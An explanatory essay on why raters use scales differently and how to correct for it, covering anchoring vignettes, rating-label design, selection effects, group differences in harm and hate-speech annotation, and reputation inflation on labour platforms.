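Items that everyone rates, like the calibration questions in the well-being survey, let researchers measure people's scales instead of avoiding them. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) used *anchoring vignettes*, short descriptions of imaginary people whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves.

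One of their surveys asked people how much say they had in getting the government to deal with issues that interested them, with five possible answers from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Respondents then answered the same question about five people without clean drinking water. Alison, at the top, has neighbours who support an opposition candidate who has promised to help and is likely to win. Jane, in the middle, thinks voting for the opposition is futile because the government is certain to win. Moses, at the bottom, can't vote and suffers in silence.

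In its simplest form, the method replaces each respondent's self-rating with its position relative to their ratings of the vignettes. With only Moses and Jane, there are five positions: below Moses, equal to Moses, between the two, equal to Jane, and above Jane. Suppose one woman rates herself 4, Moses 2 and Jane 5, and another rates herself 3, Moses 1 and Jane 2. The first woman is between Moses and Jane and the second is above Jane, so the corrected measure ranks the second woman as having more say, even though she gave herself the lower number.

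In 2002, King and colleagues surveyed 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico. Mexicans had recently voted out their long-ruling party in an election widely considered free and fair, while China had only limited local elections. Yet the Chinese respondents reported having more say in government, by 0.67 standard deviations after adjusting for age, sex and education. About 40% of them rated their own say lower than that of Moses, a character in one of the vignettes. Correcting with the vignettes reversed the difference, putting the Chinese respondents 0.36 standard deviations below the Mexicans.

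Unlike political say, eyesight can be measured objectively. In surveys in China and Slovakia, King and colleagues asked people how much difficulty they had recognising someone across a road. The uncorrected answers did not differ significantly between the countries, but the corrected answers showed worse eyesight in China, as did an eye-chart test. Because the chart and the survey use different scales, the test confirms the direction of the correction but not its size.

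The method depends on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means people apply the same standards to themselves as to the people in the vignettes. It fails if, for example, people demand more influence before crediting themselves with "a lot of say" than before crediting Alison with it. *Vignette equivalence* means everyone perceives the situation in a vignette the same way, apart from random error. King and colleagues found such a problem when they tested questions about someone who can run 20 kilometres. Some people in sub-Saharan Africa thought anyone who would even consider running so far must be peculiar or mentally ill, and so less healthy than someone who could run only five.

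Later tests raise doubts about both assumptions. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* (Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues, 2013) examined ratings of mobility and of memory and learning by people aged 50 and over in eight African and Asian countries. The researchers tested equivalence by checking whether the distances between vignettes were the same for different groups. They tested consistency in the three countries that had objective measures, such as walking speed and word recall, by comparing the thresholds implied by those measures with the thresholds implied by the vignettes. Both assumptions failed between countries, although equivalence held within some of them, and the researchers concluded that the vignettes could not correct comparisons between countries.

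With roughly 9,000 respondents for each topic, the test of equivalence could detect small violations. A correction may still reduce error when its assumptions are only roughly true, but the Hirve study doesn't show that this one does. Better vignettes may help. *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults* cites evidence that descriptions of general health are less likely to violate the assumptions than those of particular diseases. Vignettes also take up survey time. Hu, Lee and colleagues tested pictures as an alternative in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* (2022), partly because written vignettes are complex and burden respondents.

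An editor could give all her readers the same few stories as reference items. Response consistency is more plausible here than in a survey, since the reference items are stories like the rest, but readers may take more care if they know which ones are the test. Equivalence is harder. If a reference story is about sailing and Sam loves sailing, his high rating will look like leniency. The editor should also choose stories near the thresholds she wants to measure, because she can't learn who is strict with "excellent" from a story that everybody calls terrible. King and colleagues got much of the benefit from two or three well-chosen vignettes. Overlapping assignments can serve the same purpose without extra reading if the readers already share enough stories.

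### More specific answer labels

A platform can also try to make people's scales more alike by changing the answers it offers. *Designing Informative Rating Systems for Online Platforms* (Garg and Johari, 2018) analyses a 90-day randomised experiment on a large online labour market, where clients rate freelancers after a job. The feedback form already had a numeric scale, and the platform added an optional question in one of several versions. The verbal versions offered two negative answers, one neutral and three positive. The table scores all answers from 0 to 5.

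| Version | Lowest answer | Highest answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 0 | 5 | 4.59 |
| Adjectives | "Terrible" | "Best possible freelancer!" | 3.65 |
| Compared with other freelancers | "Worst freelancer I've hired" | "Best freelancer I've hired" | 3.76 |
| Compared with expectations | "Much worse than I expected" | "Beyond what I could have expected" | 3.34 |

On the numeric scale, 80.6% of ratings were 5s, while at most 35.8% of ratings on any verbal scale were the highest answer. The numeric and adjective versions used the same question, so the difference must come from the answer choices. Garg and Johari suggest that clients don't feel dishonest giving a mediocre freelancer five stars, because that has become normal, but hesitate to call the same person the best possible freelancer.

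Ratings can carry more information when they are more spread out. If 80.6% of ratings on a six-point scale are 5s, a rating can carry at most about 1.2 bits on average. If only 35.8% of ratings are the highest option, the limit is about 2.4 bits. But random answers would also spread the ratings, so the spread alone doesn't show that clients are separating good freelancers from bad ones. In a second experiment, on Mechanical Turk, Garg and Johari measured how people use different adjectives. Simulations based on these data suggested that well-chosen labels help a platform learn much faster which sellers are better.

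The verbal ratings didn't rise noticeably over the 90 days. When the same platform introduced a numeric scale in 2007, average ratings rose from about 3.8 to 4.1 stars in the first three months. The new labels may still lose their meaning eventually, since Garg and Johari estimate that a client's ratings may rise by as much as a point after 100 ratings.

Some clients didn't read all the answers. When the platform listed the six answers in random order, clients chose the first one 25% of the time, compared with the 17% expected if position made no difference. Garg and Johari estimate that up to 10–13% of clients may have picked the first answer without reading any of them.

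Specific labels also don't remove all the differences between raters, since two clients can disagree about what counts as "phenomenal". Asking clients to compare a freelancer with others they have hired replaces their private standards with their experience, which also varies. A client who has hired only outstanding freelancers may honestly rate another outstanding one "average", while a client who has hired weaker freelancers may call the same person the best they have ever hired.

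## When is a difference in base rates a real difference?

Clients may give the top answer at different rates because they have different standards, hired different freelancers, or value different things in a freelancer's work. Their own ratings can't show which explanation is right.

### Three explanations for the same numbers

Suppose Ruth reads 100 stories and calls 50 excellent, while Sam reads 100 different stories and calls 5 excellent. The table shows three ways this could have happened, using thresholds from the earlier model.

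| Explanation | Ruth | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Sam is stricter | Ordinary pile, threshold of 0 | Ordinary pile, threshold of 1.84 |
| Sam has a weaker pile | Ordinary pile, threshold of 0 | Pile with a mean 1.84 lower, threshold of 0 |
| They value different things | Praises good plots, which half of all stories have | Praises good prose, which one story in twenty has |

Under every explanation, a story has a 50% chance of praise from Ruth and a 5% chance from Sam. The probability that Ruth praises exactly 50 stories and Sam exactly 5 is therefore about 1.4% under each, and more stories of the same kind wouldn't help the editor decide between the explanations.

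The editor still has to decide which explanation is right, because each requires a different correction. If Sam is stricter, his "excellent" should count for more than Ruth's. If his pile is weaker, his "excellent" should count for less, because the stories he praises are only about as good as Ruth's average story. If they value different things, no adjustment will convert Sam's marks into Ruth's, and the editor would do better to ask about plot and prose separately.

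Having both readers judge the same 100 stories from the ordinary pile can settle the question, if we ignore perceptual error. If only the piles differed before, they will now praise the same 50. If Sam is stricter, the 5 he praises will all be among Ruth's 50. If he cares about prose and she cares about plot, and the two are unrelated, we would expect only two or three of his 5 to be among hers. All five would be there only about 3% of the time.

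Even if the readers have no stories in common, random assignment can rule out a weaker pile as the explanation for the gap. If the editor shuffles 200 stories and gives each reader 100, two readers with the same habits will rarely differ by more than about 12 percentage points. A gap of 45 points must then come from the readers, but it could still reflect either Sam's strictness or his interest in prose.

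### People choose what they rate

Outside such experiments, people mostly rate things they have chosen, and this alone can raise their base rates a great deal. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) measured the effect on LaunchCast, Yahoo!'s internet radio service, where listeners could rate songs from 1 to 5. In 2006 they asked listeners to rate ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000, then compared these ratings with those the same people had already given to songs from that set during normal use. Among the 5,400 people with at least ten earlier ratings, 4s and 5s were many times rarer for the random songs.

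The listeners don't seem to have changed their standards for the study. In about 1,700 cases, the listener had already rated the random song, and the old and new ratings agreed well. The difference must therefore have come mainly from which songs people had rated.

In a survey, 94% of the listeners said they rated songs they loved "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs that left them neutral. They did not give many low ratings, even though most were willing to rate songs they hated. This is probably because the service used their ratings to choose what to play and so left out most of the songs they would have hated.

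Marlin and colleagues used 400 of the listeners to estimate the combined effect of which songs people heard and which they chose to rate. If a listener would give a song a 5, there was a 22.5% chance that they had already rated it. The chance was 6.3% for a 4, 2.7% for a 3, 1.1% for a 2 and 1.4% for a 1.

A listener who would give each of the five ratings to a fifth of all songs has a true mean of 3. With these probabilities, their observed ratings will average 4.4, and two-thirds will be 5s. Subtracting the observed mean turns a 4 into −0.4, although the listener prefers that song to 60% of all songs. Someone with the same standards who rates randomly selected songs has a mean of 3, so their 4 becomes +1. Mean-centring therefore lowers the first listener's scores because they mostly chose songs they like.

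A model that used the estimated probabilities predicted listeners' ratings of random songs with an average error of 0.71 stars, compared with 1.21 for a model that ignored selection. The improvement was much smaller when the model used the estimates only as a starting point and had to learn the probabilities itself. So about 4,000 random ratings from 400 people supplied information that the model could not extract from 218,000 ratings of chosen songs. But the probabilities were the same for every listener, so they correct for how listeners choose on average, not for how well each one chooses.

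Researchers still use this design. *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction* (2026) takes 24 ratings of items a person chose and tests how well language models and simpler numerical methods can use them to predict that person's ratings of randomly drawn items. It also includes a test on MovieLens data, where the films to predict are ones that users chose to rate. Good predictions there don't establish that a method would work on films people would normally avoid.

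### Equal base rates can hide unequal skill

Radiologists within each hospital that Chan, Gentzkow and Yu studied saw similar patients, so self-selection doesn't explain the differences between them. The researchers used later diagnoses to identify the cases each radiologist had missed, which let them separate differences in skill from differences in threshold.

Suppose a hospital manager sees the difference in diagnosis rates and tells all the radiologists to diagnose pneumonia equally often. The next table shows what would happen under the fitted model, if 51 of every 1,000 patients have pneumonia, for a radiologist near the top of the skill range (a correlation of 0.93 with the patient's true state) and one near the bottom (0.76).

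| Per 1,000 patients | Diagnoses | Missed cases | Unnecessary diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| More skilled, at her own rate | 95 | 5 | 49 |
| Less skilled, at her own rate | 120 | 15 | 84 |
| Less skilled, at the other's rate | 95 | 19 | 63 |

With equal base rates, the radiologists look alike, but one misses more than three times as many cases as the other. Radiologists consider a missed case much worse than an unnecessary diagnosis, so the instruction does slight harm. The less skilled radiologist had a good reason to lower her threshold. Correcting her base rate doesn't give her the training she needs, or a colleague to check her readings.

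### Who finds what harmful

Many judgements, such as whether a joke is offensive, can't be checked against a later outcome. People with different experiences may answer differently without any of them being careless or strict.

All the raters in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) saw the same prompts, so item mix cannot explain the differences between them. They also shared two reference points for the harm scale: a question about the weather in Seattle for 0 and a request for help with child trafficking for 100. Raters who had more experience of online abuse or used social media more still gave higher harm ratings, while those who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ones.

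Raters' traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers included combinations of traits. Most of the variance is between prompts, which raters' traits can't explain, so traits account for a larger share of the differences between people than these figures suggest. They still predict any one person's ratings poorly. They also don't explain why people who have met more abuse online give higher ratings. These people may use the top of the scale more freely, or they may know from experience how much damage such material can do.

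Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, collected data that help separate these possibilities. They recruited 637 people from 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity, and had them rate 1,000 AI-generated images shown with their prompts. The researchers distributed the images at random within each group, and each group rated nearly all of them. Raters used the same five-point scale to rate how harmful they found an image themselves and how harmful they thought others would find it.

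| Comparison | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a woman's score is higher than a man's | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Chance that a Black rater's score is higher than a white rater's | 0.57 | 0.53 |

A value of 0.5 would mean no difference. The gaps between groups are less than half as large for harm to others as for the other question. If the groups differed only in how they used the five points, the gaps should be about the same size for both questions. This suggests that much of the difference lies in how the images affect the raters. Another possibility is that people from all groups have similar ideas about what "others" think.

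The differences also depended on the kind of image. Rastogi and colleagues simulated safety checks in which five people from one group and five from outside it rated each image. The South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 images in the bias category that the other raters would probably have passed. Age and ethnicity mattered less in most other comparisons, though South Asian raters also flagged more violent and explicit images, and Black raters more violent ones. Women flagged 9 to 14 more images than men in every category, which looks more like a lower threshold overall.

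*Just a strange pic* (2025) found that women gave AI-generated images higher harm scores, but that the depiction of their own identity did not explain the difference.

A correction for severity would distort the difference in the bias category. Suppose one group of raters gives biased images an average of 3 and violent images an average of 2, while everybody else gives both an average of 2. If there are equally many images of each kind, the group's overall mean is 2.5, half a point above everybody else's. Subtracting that half point leaves the group at 2.5 for biased images and 1.5 for violent ones. This halves the gap between the group and other raters on bias and makes the group appear unusually tolerant of violence.

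### Strict everywhere, or only on some content?

An analyst can check for this problem by estimating severity separately for each kind of content. Suppose Ruth and Sam have read the same crime stories and the same romances. Ruth alone praises 30 of the crime stories, and Sam alone praises 5. Each alone praises 12 of the romances. By the Rasch calculation used earlier, Sam is stricter by log(30/5), or 1.8 logits, on crime and no stricter on romance. The difference between these two estimates has a standard error of √(1/30 + 1/5 + 1/12 + 1/12), or 0.63, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the editor pooled the genres, she would estimate that Sam is 0.9 logits stricter on everything, which is too low for crime and too high for romance.

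Psychometricians call this *differential rater functioning*. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, looked for it in ratings of social media comments. They estimated severity twice for each of 4,276 raters, once from comments aimed at Black people and once from comments aimed at white people. They kept the items' difficulties fixed so that both estimates were on the same scale. A rater's "lean" is their severity for comments aimed at white people minus their severity for comments aimed at Black people.

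The median lean was 0.35 logits for Black annotators and −0.03 for white annotators. This means the median Black annotator's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were 1.42 times as high for comments targeting Black people as for equally hateful comments targeting white people. For the median white annotator, the ratio was 0.97. Leans also differed with annotators' politics, religion, gender and sexual orientation, but not with their income or education.

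These are differences between medians, and both groups contained people who leaned strongly each way. When the researchers tested annotators one at a time, most had no significant lean, partly because each person had rated few comments. The leans are also measured relative to the other annotators, so if everybody reacted more strongly to comments aimed at Black people, the model would score those comments as more hateful and show no lean.

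An AI judge's severity also varies with the group a comment targets. Sachdeva and Boudol estimated a severity adjustment for each pairing of nine language models with 14 target groups, and 82 of the 126 adjustments differed significantly from zero. Relative to human ratings of the same comments, all nine models were more likely to find hate in comments aimed at Muslims than their overall severity predicted, and most were less likely to find it in comments aimed at gay people.

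Groups can also interpret the questions differently. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) compared how people of different ages and personalities answered a set of questions about hate speech and found different patterns of answers. It concludes that these patterns show the differences are systematic, but don't establish what the groups believe about hate speech.

This kind of test can show that Sam is hard on crime fiction in particular, but not whether he is prejudiced against the genre or knows it better than Ruth does.

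### Error to remove or information to keep

People who treat variation between raters as error are usually thinking of the person being rated. A pupil's mark shouldn't depend on which examiner read the essay, and a moderator has to apply the same rules to everyone. People who treat the variation as information are more concerned with the raters, or with the people they resemble. If one group in ten finds a comment threatening, a majority vote will almost always label it harmless.

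Knowing what the raters were asked to do resolves part of the dispute. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) defines noise as unwanted variation that hides an item's true label, such as variation caused by inattention or unclear instructions. It counts disagreement as signal when the task requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experience, and it places labelling tasks on a spectrum between these cases. For example, an examiner who ignores the marking guide is making an error even if she has thoughtful reasons, but a person asked how harmful they find an image can't be wrong in the same way.

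Instructions don't remove all disagreement, however. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) studied 9,553 comments that people had labelled as mild, moderate or severe cyberbullying. Each comment had five annotators, who followed written guidelines with examples, but all five chose the same level for only 4.1% of the comments. Bisharat and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the subjectivity of the task, though carelessness must account for some of it.

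Trained raters can also miss the same kinds of harm. In the study of AI-generated images, raters trained in safety policy passed many images in the bias category that the larger and more varied group judged harmful. Rastogi and colleagues didn't record the trained raters' backgrounds, so the difference could come from either their training or their own experience. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) gives a practical reason to keep such differences. African American and LGBTQ raters rated some online comments differently from other raters, and models trained on their labels could outperform models trained on larger datasets from randomly assigned raters.

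In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) try to remove annotators' mistakes while keeping real disagreements between groups. Their model gives each item a separate true label for each group. It assumes that annotators report their own group's label, except that careless ones sometimes answer without regard to the item. If a woman calls a joke offensive and other women agree but men don't, the model records a difference between the groups. If nobody agrees with her, and she is often alone on other items too, the model treats her label as a probable mistake.

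The NUTMEG paper tested its model on simulated annotators, 80% from a majority group and 20% from a minority, with five labels per item. As the groups disagreed about more items, older methods, including Dawid and Skene's, recovered fewer of the minority's true labels, while NUTMEG recovered most labels for both groups. NUTMEG's estimates of each annotator's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the truth, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older model that assumes one true label for everybody. A researcher who relied on MACE could therefore dismiss good annotators as careless.

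The simulation favoured NUTMEG because it assumed, as NUTMEG does, that careful members of a group always agree. Real groups are less uniform. A conservative woman who differs from most other women in a dataset would look careless if the researcher grouped people only by gender. Partial pooling has a similar weakness because it pulls unusual raters towards an average that doesn't fit them.

Another option is to predict how opinions divide instead of choosing one answer. If 70% of women and 50% of men find a comment harmful, a model that reports 60% is closer to both groups than one that labels it harmful. Bisharat and colleagues tried this on ironic comments, using a dataset that records annotators' gender. Predicting the distribution of labels matched both men's and women's judgements better than predicting the majority label. Adjusting an existing model's output probabilities, without retraining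 it, produced most of the improvement. But the predictions still matched one gender's judgements better than the other's by about as much as before, because the model gave one distribution per comment and couldn't weigh men's and women's views differently.

Someone still has to decide which differences between raters to preserve. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues prefer the word "sensitivity" to "bias" because hate speech has no agreed true rating. They welcome sensitivity that helps minorities but reject sensitivity that supports white supremacy. Their statistical model would detect both in the same way, so choosing between them requires a moral judgement that can't be derived from the ratings.

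### Rationing praise and inflating it

So far, raters have not known how others would use their ratings. Once they know that rare signals count for more, they can make theirs rare on purpose. Suppose the editor weights praise by its surprisal and Ruth wants her friend's story in the magazine. If she keeps praising half of what she reads, her "excellent" for the friend's story has a weight of 1 bit. If she withholds the word from the other 99 stories in her pile, its weight rises to 6.6 bits, although she has learned nothing more about the story.

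Corrections for leniency can be gamed in the same way. Under the simplified formula for Community Notes, someone who wanted to promote one note could mark many others unhelpful. If this lowered the rater's offset from 0.3 to −0.3, a "helpful" for the favoured note would exceed the prediction by 0.8 instead of 0.2. Shared items offer some protection, because an editor can see from them that Ruth now ignores stories that every other reader admires. An editor who weights praise by a likelihood ratio estimated from the shared stories would then reduce the weight of hers.

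The opposite problem, raters giving high ratings too freely, is better documented in online markets. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large labour market where employers rate freelancers after a job. The share of workers who received a perfect five stars rose from 33% to 85% in six years. Average ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces for which they had data over time.

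Workers might have improved, or employers might have lowered their standards. This is the same problem as with Ruth and Sam, except that it compares two periods instead of two readers. Filippas and colleagues used other signs of satisfaction to distinguish between the explanations. For part of the period, the platform also asked employers for private ratings that workers and other employers couldn't see. Average private ratings fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire a worker again, 28.4% publicly gave that worker four or more stars.

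For a longer comparison, the researchers trained a model to predict the number of stars from the wording of early written comments, then applied it to later ones. The predicted ratings rose, so employers had probably become somewhat more satisfied, but the actual ratings rose much more. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

By this method, lower standards accounted for more than half of the rise. An earlier version of the study, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), put the share at 35% to 45% or more. In the version published in 2022, Filippas and colleagues attribute "much" of the rise to inflation. If employers' language had also become kinder, all these estimates would be too low.

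Filippas and colleagues think employers inflate ratings mainly to avoid hurting workers. After ten months, the platform began showing future employers each worker's average private rating, so a low rating could now keep a worker from being hired. The private ratings started rising at once, while the tone of the written comments changed little. Fear of retaliation can't easily explain the rise, because the platform combined the ratings in batches and workers usually couldn't tell who had given which score.

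This also explains why the ratings kept rising. A four does a worker little damage when only a third of workers have five stars, but it makes the worker look bad when 85% do. Employers who would once have given a four then give a five, which makes the remaining fours even more damaging.

Calibrating each employer's ratings could strengthen this effect. If a platform treated a four from an employer who normally gives fives as a serious complaint, it would interpret that employer's past ratings more accurately. But employers who found out would have another reason to avoid giving fours.
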